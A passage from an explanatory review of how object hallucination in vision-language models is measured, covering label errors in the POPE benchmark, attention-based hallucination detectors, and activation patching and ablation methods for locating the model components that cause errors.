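Neuhaus and Hein checked POPE's labels by having two people re-annotate all 500 photographs and agree on whether each object was visible, not visible or a borderline case. They found many more errors among the "yes" labels:

| POPE label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (same questions in all splits) | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
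| "No", adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |

The wrong "yes" labels mostly involve lookalikes, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. The wrong "no" labels involve objects that are easy to overlook, such as people behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. Borderline cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

Few of the objects labeled absent are mislabeled, but hallucinations are also rare, so the labeling errors matter. On the adversarial split, about 33 of the 1,500 objects labeled absent are actually in the image, and another 110 are borderline. A perfect observer who said "yes" to the 33 and to half of the borderline cases would have 88 "yes" answers scored as wrong without hallucinating once, more than Qwen2.5-VL-7B's total of 78.

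*SpecLook* (2026) shows how much wrong labels can matter. It describes a system that decides when a question needs a closer look at the image. After a single look, the system gave 234 answers that POPE marked wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these were right, 41 were to ambiguous questions, and 56 were still wrong. Since many of POPE's "yes" labels are wrong, a good part of the 137 were probably correct "no" answers that POPE had scored as missed objects.

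Label errors also put some hallucinations among the correct "yes" answers, so a researcher comparing correct and wrong "yes" answers would have hallucinations in both groups. InternVL2.5-26B answered "no" for only 98 of the 1,500 objects that POPE lists as present. About 140 of the 1,500 aren't in the photographs, so the model must have wrongly said "yes" to at least about 42 of them.

Because the faulty "yes" labels reward models that say "yes" readily, correcting them changed the ranking of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested. These are some of the largest moves, by average F1 over the three splits:

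| Model | Yes-rate on POPE | Rank on POPE | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 1 | 10 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 4 | 12 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 12 | 2 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 14 | 4 |

The corrected set, RePOPE, is an easy improvement for circuit studies because it uses the same photographs. However, it has fewer questions, with 2,684 of the original 3,000 remaining in the adversarial split.

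### How much room is left

The original labels leave almost no room for improvement on POPE's adversarial split. A perfect observer would disagree with about 6% of the labels, and another 11% of the questions are ambiguous. If half of the observer's answers to the ambiguous questions matched the labels, its accuracy would be about 89%. InternVL3-8B already scores 90%. A model can score higher than the observer only by guessing how COCO's annotators settled the borderline cases or by making the same mistakes they did.

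Slightly more error remains with the corrected labels. The best of the 17 models reached 94.9% accuracy averaged over the three splits, and InternVL2.5-78B, one of the top models, still gave about 60 wrong "yes" answers per split. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven open models scored between 94% and 98% on a sample of POPE questions. The sample seems easy, because LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 94% on it but about 85% on the full set.

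So POPE no longer separates good models well, but those models can still hallucinate. In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), researchers removed an essential part of the object in each image and asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, whether that part was there. The models often reported the missing part as visible. The researchers describe their dataset as too small to rank the models. Neuhaus and Hein recommend using DASH-B alongside POPE, since it has a similar format but its absent objects are harder for models to rule out.

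### Answers that survive without the object

High scores also don't show that a model looked at the object it was asked about. When Lan and colleagues randomly deleted 75% of the image tokens, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and a small Qwen3 model fell by only about 3%. With three quarters of the image area blacked out, all seven models still scored between 76% and 81%. Without any image, six of them fell to 50% or 51% and the seventh to 57%, so they do use vision.

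The researchers then took questions about objects that were present and hid or replaced those objects. They blacked out either the object's exact outline or a whole box around it, or had an image generator swap it for something unrelated. The models often kept saying "yes":

| Model | Original | Outline blacked out | Box blacked out | Object swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
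| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |

The column for outlines is the least informative, because a black shape with four legs and a back is still good evidence of a chair. A box hides the shape but leaves the table beside it visible, so it is reasonable to guess that a chair is behind the box. The swapped images provide the best test, because something else is clearly visible where the chair stood. A "yes" for one of these images is a hallucination, as long as the photograph has no second chair.

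Lan and colleagues also measured how strongly the models favoured "yes". The preference weakened when the object disappeared, even where the answer stayed the same, so some of the visual evidence still affected the models.

When Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as a third option, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B never chose it, even when they were given no image. Some wrong "yes" answers may therefore be guesses, even when the model could have answered "unknown".

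### Which comparison suits a circuit study

*H-POPE* (Pham and Schott, 2024) follows each question about an object with questions about its colour, material or shape. In the hardest version, the wrong attribute belongs to something else in the picture, so the model might be asked whether a road sign is green when the tree behind it is. The models did worst on these questions. They also leaned towards "yes" on objects but mostly towards "no" on attributes. On the random version, InstructBLIP answered "yes" to 55% of the object questions and 37% of the attribute questions.

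This makes attribute questions a useful control. A component that raises "yes" on both object and attribute questions probably contributes to a general yes-bias, while one that does so only on object questions is worth examining further. But H-POPE doesn't isolate the cause of a wrong "yes" about an object, and attribute labels have their own problems. In one published exchange, the model says a fence isn't iron because it is metal, and the answer counts as wrong.

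*BEAF* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2024) changes the image instead of the question. It adds 1,727 edited copies of POPE's 500 photographs, each with one kind of object removed. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to 93.9% of the questions about these objects before the removal and 61.4% afterwards. It was right both before and after the removal for only 32.6% of the questions, although its accuracy over the whole dataset was 79.7%. If each edited image supplies one such question, the 61.4% amounts to over 1,000 hallucinations, compared with 182 on POPE's adversarial split.

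In any comparison of wrong and correct "yes" answers, a component whose activity differs may simply be responding to the real object rather than causing the wrong answer. This includes the obvious pair for a circuit study, in which the model answers "yes" to the same question before and after the chair is removed from the image.

A cleaner comparison keeps the chair absent and changes the rest of the scene. Suppose a photograph shows a table and no chair, and the model wrongly says "yes" when asked about a chair. If it says "no" once an editor removes the table, only the table can have caused the error, because the question and the correct answer are the same in both runs. The BEAF data should contain such pairs, because Moon and colleagues also asked about objects other than the removed one. In one scene, removing a vase or a book corrected most of the model's wrong answers. Across all the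 questions about objects other than the removed one, LLaVA-1.5-7B changed its answer 5.6% of the time, or roughly 1,000 times, though only some of those changes will be from a wrong "yes" to a correct "no".

The answer still changes within such a pair, so components that merely produce the word "yes" will stand out. Pairs in which removing a real chair turns a correct "yes" into a correct "no" can serve as a control. A component that matters in both sets of pairs probably helps answer chair questions in general, while one that matters only when the table is removed is a better candidate for causing the hallucination. This design finds only errors that depend on context, so it would miss an error caused by a coat that looks like a chair.

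Edited images also need checking. Moon and colleagues had people inspect and retouch theirs, because a leftover shadow or a cat's tail can reveal the removed object. The editing program may also fill the gap with something typical of the scene, so *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) repeats its tests with images from a second program. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of model internals, already uses COCO photographs with one object removed to filter out cases in which the model finds the object from context alone. The original and edited images should go to the model in separate runs, since *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found that showing them side by side often made questions about an object's existence harder.

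## Can a hallucination be read from the model's internal activity?

Many methods for reducing hallucination assume that the model reports a chair that isn't there because it attends too little to the image and relies on its language prior instead. Researchers can check this by adding up the share of attention that goes to the image tokens, since each head divides a total weight of 1 among the positions available to it. If that share is lower for hallucinated objects, it could at least be used to detect hallucinations.

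### How much attention goes to the image

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, call this share the visual attention ratio. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 COCO photographs, and its captions contained 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated objects. For each object word, they averaged the ratio over the heads in each layer and added up the averages for layers 5 to 18. If the image received 30% of the attention in each of these 14 layers, the word would score 4.2. Real objects scored higher on average than hallucinated ones.

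The summed ratio reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.74. AUROC, the usual measure of how well such a score separates two groups, is the probability that the score correctly orders a random pair, one from each group. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A small neural network given each head's ratio separately for layers 5 to 18 did better, with an AUROC of 0.90. But it also reached 0.90 with layers 0 to 4, 0.87 with layers 19 to 26 and 0.84 with layers 27 to 31. Hallucination can be detected almost everywhere in the model, so detecting it in a layer is weak evidence that the error starts there.

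Jiang and colleagues then increased the model's attention to the image. Doing this in layers 5 to 18 cut the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 53% to 25%. The share stayed at 53% when they did it in layers 19 to 26, even though their network detected hallucinations almost as well there.

Even the successful change doesn't show that the model gave the image too little attention. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) points out that giving the image more weight also reduces the influence of the other inputs, and that this reduction might explain the improvement.

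### Reading image tokens as words

*Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic difference in the amount of attention that real and hallucinated objects received. The study used the same model on 500 photographs but measured layers 20 to 27, where object words draw most heavily on the image. The researchers therefore examined what the model had extracted from the patches it attended to.

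For this they used the logit lens, which scores the vocabulary words against a vector from an earlier layer, as the model normally does only after its last layer:

word probabilities = softmax(W × intermediate vector)

W is the matrix of vocabulary vectors, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For an image token, the calculation gives the words that best match the token's vector. The lamp experiment on LLaVA ranked words in much the same way.

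When the model correctly wrote "suitcase", the image patches it attended to most decoded to "suit" or "lug", the beginnings of "suitcase" and "luggage". When it hallucinated a cell phone, it attended to a blurry patch of ground that didn't decode to anything like a phone. A detector based on this mismatch achieved an F1 of 0.79 on captions, compared with 0.68 for the summed visual attention ratio.

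A failure to decode is hard to interpret, because W is trained to decode the last layer. Jiang and colleagues found that the decoded words had little to do with the patches in layers 5 to 18 but matched them in layers 19 to 26. The earlier layers may not yet represent the objects, or they may represent them in a form that W can't decode. A patch that doesn't decode to "phone" could therefore still make the model more likely to output that word.

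Wang, Yang and colleagues also covered the image patches that the model attended to most and had it write a new caption. About two thirds of the hallucinated objects disappeared, including a "bowl" that came from a round, ceramic-looking area. The rest, such as a microwave in a description of a kitchen, remained while attention moved elsewhere. They attribute the objects that disappeared to ambiguous visual evidence and those that remained to context.

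This is better evidence about causes than an attention map, because the researchers changed the input and observed the result. But covering part of a photograph can change a caption for many reasons. Covering random patches of the same size would show how many of the objects disappear from the caption anyway.

### Why the attention results conflict

The two groups measured different layers, but this doesn't fully explain their disagreement. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, returned to layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5-7B with 5,000 photographs. They found that attention to the image falls as a caption gets longer, and that hallucinated objects tend to come late. These two facts can create a difference in the overall averages that doesn't exist at any given position, as in this invented example:

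| Position in caption | Real objects | Their average attention | Hallucinated objects | Their average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.32 |
| Late | 30 | 0.10 | 40 | 0.12 |
| All | 120 | 0.25 | 50 | 0.16 |

In this example, hallucinated objects receive more attention than real ones both early and late, but less overall because most of them appear late, when attention is lower. This reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox. In the real data, hallucinated objects received at least as much image attention as real ones at most positions. The model also attends more to the image when it first mentions an object, and it repeats real objects more often than hallucinated ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention largely disappeared.

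Their own detector reaches an AUROC of 0.935 on captions. It combines the attention of individual heads, the model's confidence, the word's position and the number of repetitions. The last two help predict hallucinations, but they aren't components of the network that anyone could switch off.

Position might also explain a conflict about attention to the words the model has already written. *PAS* (2025) treats high attention to these words as a warning sign of hallucination, whereas *AdaIAT* (2026) describes a method that increases it to reduce hallucinations. Hallucinations tend to come late, when there is more earlier text to attend to, so their position alone could produce the high attention.

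### Weighting attention by its effect

An attention head may give a large weight to a word that barely affects its output. *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and calls the size of the product saliency. The gradient measures how much the prediction error would change if the weight changed slightly. A weight of 0.4 with a gradient of 0.01 has a saliency of 0.004, while a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.5 has a saliency of 0.05, so the smaller weight matters more.

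In LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, the earlier words of a caption had high saliency when the next word was correct and low saliency when it was hallucinated, even where the attention maps looked alike. The researchers conclude that the model hallucinates when it loses track of what it has written, and they call this link causal. But saliency is calculated from gradients, and a gradient only describes the effect of a very small change to one weight. It doesn't show that the low saliency produced the wrong word, or that removing a component would change the word.

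Strengthening attention to recent words raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE from 84.0% to 87.3%. This is weak support for the forgetting account, because the model normally answers a POPE question with its first word and so has no earlier output to forget. The published formula counts every position after the image as earlier output, which on POPE would include the question. The gain may therefore come from more attention to the question.

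### Attention on POPE questions

POPE answers always come in the same place, which avoids the problem of position in a caption. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether focused attention predicts a correct answer, using the number of separate clusters of attended patches and how widely attention was spread over the image. Over 3,090 questions from POPE and other tasks, the correlations with correctness were 0.001 and −0.012. On 1,000 adversarial POPE questions, the AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level, for each of three models.

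In one example from another dataset, PaliGemma attended to a dog that was clearly wearing a red collar but answered "no" when asked whether the dog had one. Still, covering the top 30% of attended patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma.

The result on POPE is limited because a correct "no" has no object to focus on. Suppose attention is focused whenever the model finds something that looks like a chair. Focus would accompany correct answers when there is a chair and wrong answers when there isn't, and the two relationships could cancel out. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) associates sharply focused attention with real objects in captions, where every object the model names amounts to a "yes". Focus is therefore a poor general measure of reliability, but it might still separate correct from wrong "yes" answers.

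Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, show how much the task matters. They compared several detectors on captions and on POPE, including their own, which tracks how attention to the image shifts from layer to layer. It then covers the important patches to see how much the word's probability changes. A much simpler detector uses only the entropy of the output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many words. These are the AUROCs:

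| Detector | Model | Captions | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed visual attention ratio | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| | InternVL-2.5-4B | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Output entropy | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| | InternVL-2.5-4B | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Attention shifts and masking | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.83 | 0.83 |
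| | InternVL-2.5-4B | 0.87 | 0.81 |

On captions, attention contains information about hallucination that the model's uncertainty doesn't. On POPE, output entropy performs about as well as the most elaborate detector and requires no access to the model's internals.

### Heads that depart from their usual pattern

The detector in *Role-Break in Attention Heads* scores much higher on POPE. Wang and colleagues divide each head's attention at the answer word among four sources: the system prompt (fixed instructions that come before the user's input), the image, the question and the model's own output. They compare these shares with the head's averages on correct answers. For example, if a head normally gives the image 50% of its attention, with a standard deviation of 5 points, a share of 40% is two standard deviations below average. The actual detector uses logarithms of ratios between the shares,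 which give three independent numbers per head, or 3,072 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. A linear classifier combines them.

Keeping the attention heads separate matters most in captions, where averaging the heads in each layer lowered the AUROC for LLaVA-1.5-7B from about 0.93 to 0.83. Some heads attend more to the image during a hallucination and others less, so averaging can hide these differences. This is another reason studies of total attention can disagree.

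On POPE, the AUROC ranged from 0.906 for MiniGPT-4 to 0.974 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Averaged over six models, the AUROC was 0.961 using attention to the question alone and 0.954 using attention to the image alone, close to the 0.965 using all four sources. These scores therefore don't point to a shortage of visual attention in particular.

The researchers checked that the detector wasn't just recognising the "Yes" or "No" they had supplied as the answer to each question. A classifier given only that word scored 0.500. When they trained and tested the detector on "Yes" answers alone, it still scored between 0.924 and 0.976, and the results for "No" were similar.

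These controls rule out the word itself as the explanation, but they leave a more serious problem. When the supplied answer is always "Yes", it is a hallucination exactly when the object is absent. The detector therefore only needs to identify whether the object is present, which the model has usually determined already.

LLaVA-1.5-7B's results on the adversarial split show how much this can inflate a score. Supplying "Yes" as the answer to all 3,000 questions produces 1,500 "hallucinations", but the model itself makes only 182 of them. A detector that flags every question where the model prefers "no" would catch the other 1,318, with 326 false alarms, but would miss all 182 of the model's own errors. Ranking the questions by how strongly the model prefers "no" would give an AUROC of about 0.92 under the signal detection assumptions used earlier. A detector can therefore score highly by reading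 the model's answer, without any information about when that answer is wrong.

Published results are consistent with this. On the *Role-Break* data, the probability that LLaVA-1.5-7B gives to the supplied word detects hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.93, without using attention. Wen and colleagues, who designed their detector to check answers that the model produces, report 0.79 for the same measure and model. This measure requires no training, so the gap must come from differences in the examples or the evaluation. DHCP, a trained detector that uses the pattern of attention over the image, scores 0.94 on the *Role-Break* data and 0.61 in Wen and colleagues' results.

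Wang and colleagues also tested their detector on the model's own answers, reversing each answer it flagged. LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy rose from 86.4% to 89.3%. Some of this gain could come from a better threshold for saying "yes", since Bendre and colleagues gained 1.4 points just by adding a constant to the score of "yes". Reversing flagged answers produced almost no net gain for the four main models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, on the adversarial split, which most circuit studies use.

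### Information beyond the answer

Some evidence suggests that a model's internal activity contains more information about its errors than its answer does. *CLOSE* (2026) asked models whether the objects in their captions were really there and grouped the objects by the probability of "yes". Within a group, this probability separated real from hallucinated objects with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.77. Adding the models' hidden states, the vectors in the residual stream, raised this to 0.65 to 0.86. The signal was strongest about halfway through the network. The results of Bendre and colleagues' classifier for LLaVA's "yes" answers on POPE also suggest this.

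Mann and colleagues report higher scores for classifiers trained on hidden states, with AUROCs of 0.956 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.738 for PaliGemma and 0.971 for Qwen2-VL on adversarial POPE questions. These figures need checking, because the paper gives the same three for LLaVA-Bench, a set of 90 open-ended questions. Agreement to three decimal places for every model would be surprising on such different tests.

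### Why a detector may not identify a cause

Even a perfect detector of naturally occurring errors could be detecting their consequences rather than their causes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the unusual attention they found might cause a hallucination, result from it or reflect attempted self-correction. Their detector uses all layers, including those after the answer has largely formed. The deepest quarter of the layers alone gave an average AUROC of 0.955 on POPE, compared with 0.791 for the shallowest quarter.

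Using the logit lens, Mann and colleagues found that correct and incorrect answers in LLaVA-1.5 begin to diverge at layer 21 of 32 and are furthest apart at layer 24. But activity that predicts a hallucination may not cause it. For example, a head in layer 30 might become active whenever "yes" and "no" have nearly equal scores. Its activity would predict many hallucinations, because models make more mistakes when the scores are close, but removing the head might not change any answers. The classifier's weights wouldn't show whether removing a head matters, since they reflect only how useful each head is for prediction. When Mann and colleagues switched off the five neurons most useful to their LLaVA classifier, accuracy on 200 questions fell by only 2 points.

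A detector can also miss a component that causes errors. For example, a component might add 0.5 to the score of "yes" on every question. Its activity would be the same whether the answer was right or wrong, so its AUROC would be 0.5. But removing it would turn every hallucination in which "yes" had won by less than 0.5 into a correct "no".

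## How do researchers test whether a component causes an error?

To test whether a component that predicts hallucinations also helps cause them, researchers change its activity while the model runs and see whether the answer changes. The main technique is activation patching, which copies activity from one run of the model into another.

### Three runs of the model

Take a photograph of a laid table without a chair and the question "Is there a chair in the image?". The standard procedure, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe for text, has three runs:

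1. Clean run: the model processes the original input, and the researcher stores the activity of its components.
2. Corrupted run: the model processes an altered input, such as the same photograph with noise added to the image tokens.
3. Patched run: the model processes the altered input again, but the researcher replaces one component's activity with its stored value from the clean run.

Each run gives a logit difference, Δ (here, "no" minus "yes"). Two quantities follow:

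total effect = Δ(clean) − Δ(corrupted)

indirect effect = Δ(patched) − Δ(corrupted)

The total effect measures how much the corruption changed the model's preference. The indirect effect measures how much of that change comes back when the researcher restores one component. Here are invented results for the same attention head on two photographs without a chair:

| | Model correctly says "no" | Model wrongly says "yes" |
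|---|---|---|
| Δ, clean run | +2.0 | −0.8 |
| Δ, corrupted run | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Δ, patched run | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Total effect | +1.6 | −1.2 |
| Indirect effect | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Indirect ÷ total | 25% | 25% |

In most studies of text models, the clean run gives the right answer, so a component with a large positive effect helps the model answer correctly. When the model hallucinates, the clean run gives the wrong answer. The total effect is then negative because the original photograph pushes the model towards the wrong "yes", and any component that transmits the photograph's influence also has a negative indirect effect.

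The head in the example may work the same way in both cases, since it passes on a quarter of the photograph's influence each time. A negative indirect effect during hallucination is therefore not enough to show that a component is a source of hallucination. Liu and colleagues found a similar change of sign in components they associate with correct answers.

The percentage is unreliable when the total effect is small. If the corrupted run for the second photograph gave −0.7 instead of +0.4, the total effect would be −0.1, and an indirect effect of −0.3 would be 300% of it. A few questions like this can dominate an average.

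### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Researchers can also copy a component's activity from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising, and they call copying from clean to corrupted denoising. Noising tests whether the component's activity is necessary to keep the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

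Restoring components in the corrupted run and corrupting them in the clean run can pick out different components. Suppose that in the clean run, an MLP sublayer produces the wrong "yes" using information from two heads. One head indicates that the photograph shows a meal, the other supplies the word "chair", and the sublayer raises "yes" only when it receives both. The corrupted run uses a street scene and a question about a fork, to which the model answers "no". Restoring either head alone has no effect, because the sublayer still lacks the other input. Of the three, only the sublayer brings back the "yes" when restored alone. But corrupting any one of the three in the clean run removes the "yes".

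Suppose instead that one head responds to the tablecloth and the other to the plates, and that the sublayer needs only one of them. Restoring either head brings back the "yes", but corrupting just one doesn't remove it, because the other still works. Noising therefore misses both heads in this case, as denoising did in the first.

Denoising also makes late components look more important, because their stored activity already reflects all the earlier computation. In the extreme case, copying the residual stream at the final position after the last layer restores the answer completely but doesn't show where the error began.

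An ordinary patch affects every later component that uses the patched one. Path patching lets the change reach only one chosen receiver. For example, restoring a head in layer 5 might raise the score of "yes" by 0.5. The head might act only through a head in layer 20, or it might raise the score directly while the later head amplifies its signal. Ordinary patching gives 0.5 in both cases. If the researcher patches only the direct path from the layer-5 head to the output, the effect is zero in the first case and positive in the second.

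Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "path patching" differently in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*. Their formula replaces a head's activity for the whole rest of the model, which is ordinary activation patching.

### Removing a component or turning it down

Ablation doesn't need a second input. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the component's average over many inputs. Partial scaling weakens the output by multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1. All three test necessity by measuring what the model does without some or all of the component's contribution.

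The choice of replacement can decide the result. Suppose that a head pushes towards "yes" by 1.3 on the chair question and by 1.0 on an average question. If we count only its direct contribution, the interventions give:

| Intervention | Remaining push towards "yes" | Δ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | −0.8 | "yes" |
| Zero ablation | 0 | +0.5 | "no" |
| Mean ablation | 1.0 | −0.5 | "yes" |
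| Scaling to one half | 0.65 | −0.15 | "yes" |

Zero ablation corrects the answer, but most of what it removes is yes-bias, the contribution toward "yes" that the head makes on nearly every question. Mean ablation keeps that bias and removes only the 0.3 specific to this question. Two researchers using different methods could therefore disagree about whether the head is necessary for the hallucination, even though both measured correctly.

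Heimersheim and Nanda find mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for a component's activity. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that methods vary greatly and that researchers haven't agreed on best practice. Any of these replacements can give later components input unlike anything they received in training, so an answer may change because the model is malfunctioning. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching from a real second input in most situations.

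Any of these methods can support only limited conclusions. If an ablation changes a behaviour, researchers can conclude that this particular ablation has this effect on the tested prompts, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026). They can't conclude that the removed part is the only mechanism behind the behaviour, or that the effect will hold for other prompts.

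### What the corrupted input changes

Patching can find only components whose activity differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that deal with the person, but not components that make the answer a country, because those behave the same way in both runs.

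This matters for language priors. If the word "chair" makes the model favour "yes" whatever the image shows, the components responsible may behave in the same way with a noisy image as with a clear one, so patching them does nothing. A prior that the table triggers is easier to find, because the noise hides the table. For the absent chair, researchers could use any of these corruptions:

| Corrupted input | What differs from the clean run | What patching can find | Main weakness |
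|---|---|---|---|
| Same photograph with noise on the image tokens | All visual information | Components that carry anything from the image | The model never saw such input in training |
| A photograph of a street | The whole scene | Components that respond to the scene | Many things change at once |
| Same photograph with the table removed | The table | Components that carry the table's influence | The edit may leave traces |
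| Same photograph, question about a book | The object's name | Components that depend on what the user asks | The names differ in other ways too |

Liu and colleagues add random noise to every image token, with a standard deviation three times that of the clean tokens. In text models, Zhang and Nanda found that noise and meaningful changes can give different results. They tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which it should complete with "Mary". Some of its attention heads copy the name they attend to, and on clean sentences 58% of these heads' attention went to the correct name.

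When the researchers changed the second "John" to "Mary", these heads worked as before, but with the two names exchanged. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention between the names, at 26% and 21%. Restoring an earlier group of heads recovered the full logit difference after the name change but only 49% of it after the noise. The noise removed the information and also disturbed the mechanism the researchers wanted to study.

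Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison with images in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and an older VLM, BLIP, to choose between two answers, and corrupted the image by replacing it with one that differed in a single respect, such as a goat lying on grass instead of a puppy. Early and middle MLP layers had large effects with these pairs, whereas only the last MLP layer stood out with noise. In BLIP, images edited by a generative model gave much the same pattern as the real pairs.

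Nobody knows the true pattern for these models, so the experiment can't prove that noise gives the wrong one. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that the image pairs are more reliable because their results resemble those from exchanging words in the question. However, the paired photographs also differ in background, and the questions tested recognition of what is in the image, not hallucination. Still, using edited images might identify different layers from the ones Liu and colleagues found with noise. Repeating their analysis with the table removed from the image would test this.

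Removing an object from an image changes more than the tokens where it stood. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), researchers took an image with two shapes and made a copy with one removed. They ran a shape-counting vision model on both images, then copied middle-layer activity at the remaining shape from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. The model's count changed from 1 to 2, because information about the removed shape had spread to the other shape's tokens. Similarly, information about the table may already have reached the image tokens of the plates. *V-SEAM* (2025) describes a method for VLMs that edits objects, attributes or relations in an image but restores activity only at the edited tokens, so it could miss this kind of influence.

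The best token positions to patch also depend on what differs between the two runs. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), researchers gave nine VLMs images of recoloured objects, such as a blue banana, and copied in activity from a run with the normal image. Patching only the text tokens changed 0% to 2% of the answers. In the three larger models they tested, patching the image tokens alone had the same effect as patching the whole sequence.

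By contrast, *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) kept the image the same and changed the question. It showed models a blue strawberry and asked either what colour that strawberry was or what colour strawberries usually are. Patching only the last token often changed the answer when done late enough in the network. These results are compatible because a change to the image first makes a difference at the image tokens, and that difference has to reach the last token to affect the answer. If only the question changes, the difference in a model such as LLaVA can exist only at the text positions, which come after the image.

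Jiang, Wu and colleagues also use the same image with two questions, one neutral and one that wrongly assumes an object is present. For the laid table, the second question could be "What colour is the chair?" They use this comparison to find heads that respond to the misleading wording. A POPE question doesn't assume that there is a chair, so different heads may cause the model to wrongly answer "yes".

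### The corrupted model's default answer

Liu and colleagues checked that noise reduced every model's accuracy to about 50%. That could mean random guessing, but also the same answer to every question. The difference matters because both effects use the corrupted run as their starting point. The examples below use the same two photographs as before but vary what the model prefers when the image is noisy:

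| Preference in corrupted run | Δ, corrupted run | Total effect, correct "no" | Total effect, wrong "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | +1.5 | +0.5 | −2.3 |
| Neither | 0 | +2.0 | −0.8 |
| "Yes" | −1.5 | +3.5 | +0.7 |

If the corrupted model is biased strongly enough toward "yes", the total effect for the hallucination becomes positive. The original photograph makes the wrong "yes" less certain, so the photograph and the components that transmit its influence appear helpful. If the corrupted model is biased toward "no", the same components appear harmful. Accuracy in the corrupted run could be 50% in all three rows.

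In another experiment in the same study, Liu and colleagues set the components they associate with correct answers to zero, and accuracy fell to 50% or 51% in all five models. In four of them the hallucination rate was also zero, so they were answering "no" to everything. The fifth, InternVL3-8B, hallucinated on 48% of the absent objects, which is close to guessing. The noisy runs may not behave this way, but Yin and colleagues found that noisy images made LLaVA-1.5-7B say "yes" less often. Reporting the yes-rate of the noisy runs alongside their accuracy would show whether they also shift toward "no".

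The way researchers measure the model's answer can also hide a component's effect. Zhang and Nanda advise against using probabilities. If the corrupted model gives the correct answer a probability of 3%, a component that works against that answer can lower it by at most 3 percentage points, so its effect looks tiny. In their experiments, they missed one of two heads known to work against the correct name when they used probability, but found both when they used the logit difference.

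The logit difference can also mislead when an intervention damages the model. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such damage can bring the scores of all words closer together. This might move a hallucination's logit difference from −0.8 to −0.1, which looks like a correction. Researchers can catch this by checking the two scores separately and by applying the same intervention to questions that the model answers correctly, where general damage would also move the logit difference toward zero.

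### When several components carry the same signal

Removing one of several redundant components may have no effect, and other components may take over only after the removal. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which become active when a researcher disrupts the heads that normally do the task. In one study, such compensation replaced about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that normally contributes 1.0 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.3.

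To detect redundancy, researchers compare the effect of restoring a whole group with the effects of restoring its members one by one:

interaction = joint effect − sum of single effects

If two heads carry the same evidence, restoring either alone might change the logit difference by 0.6, and restoring both might change it by 0.7. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, or 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, a sign of redundancy. If each head carries only half of what the model needs, restoring either alone might have no effect, while restoring both changes the logit difference by 1.0. The interaction is +1.0.

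However, a chain of components also gives a negative interaction. If one head only passes its signal to a later head, restoring either head gives 0.6, and so does restoring both. The interaction is then −0.6, even though the signal has no spare copy. Ablation can distinguish a chain from a pair of redundant copies, because removing one link breaks the chain, while removing one copy leaves the other working.

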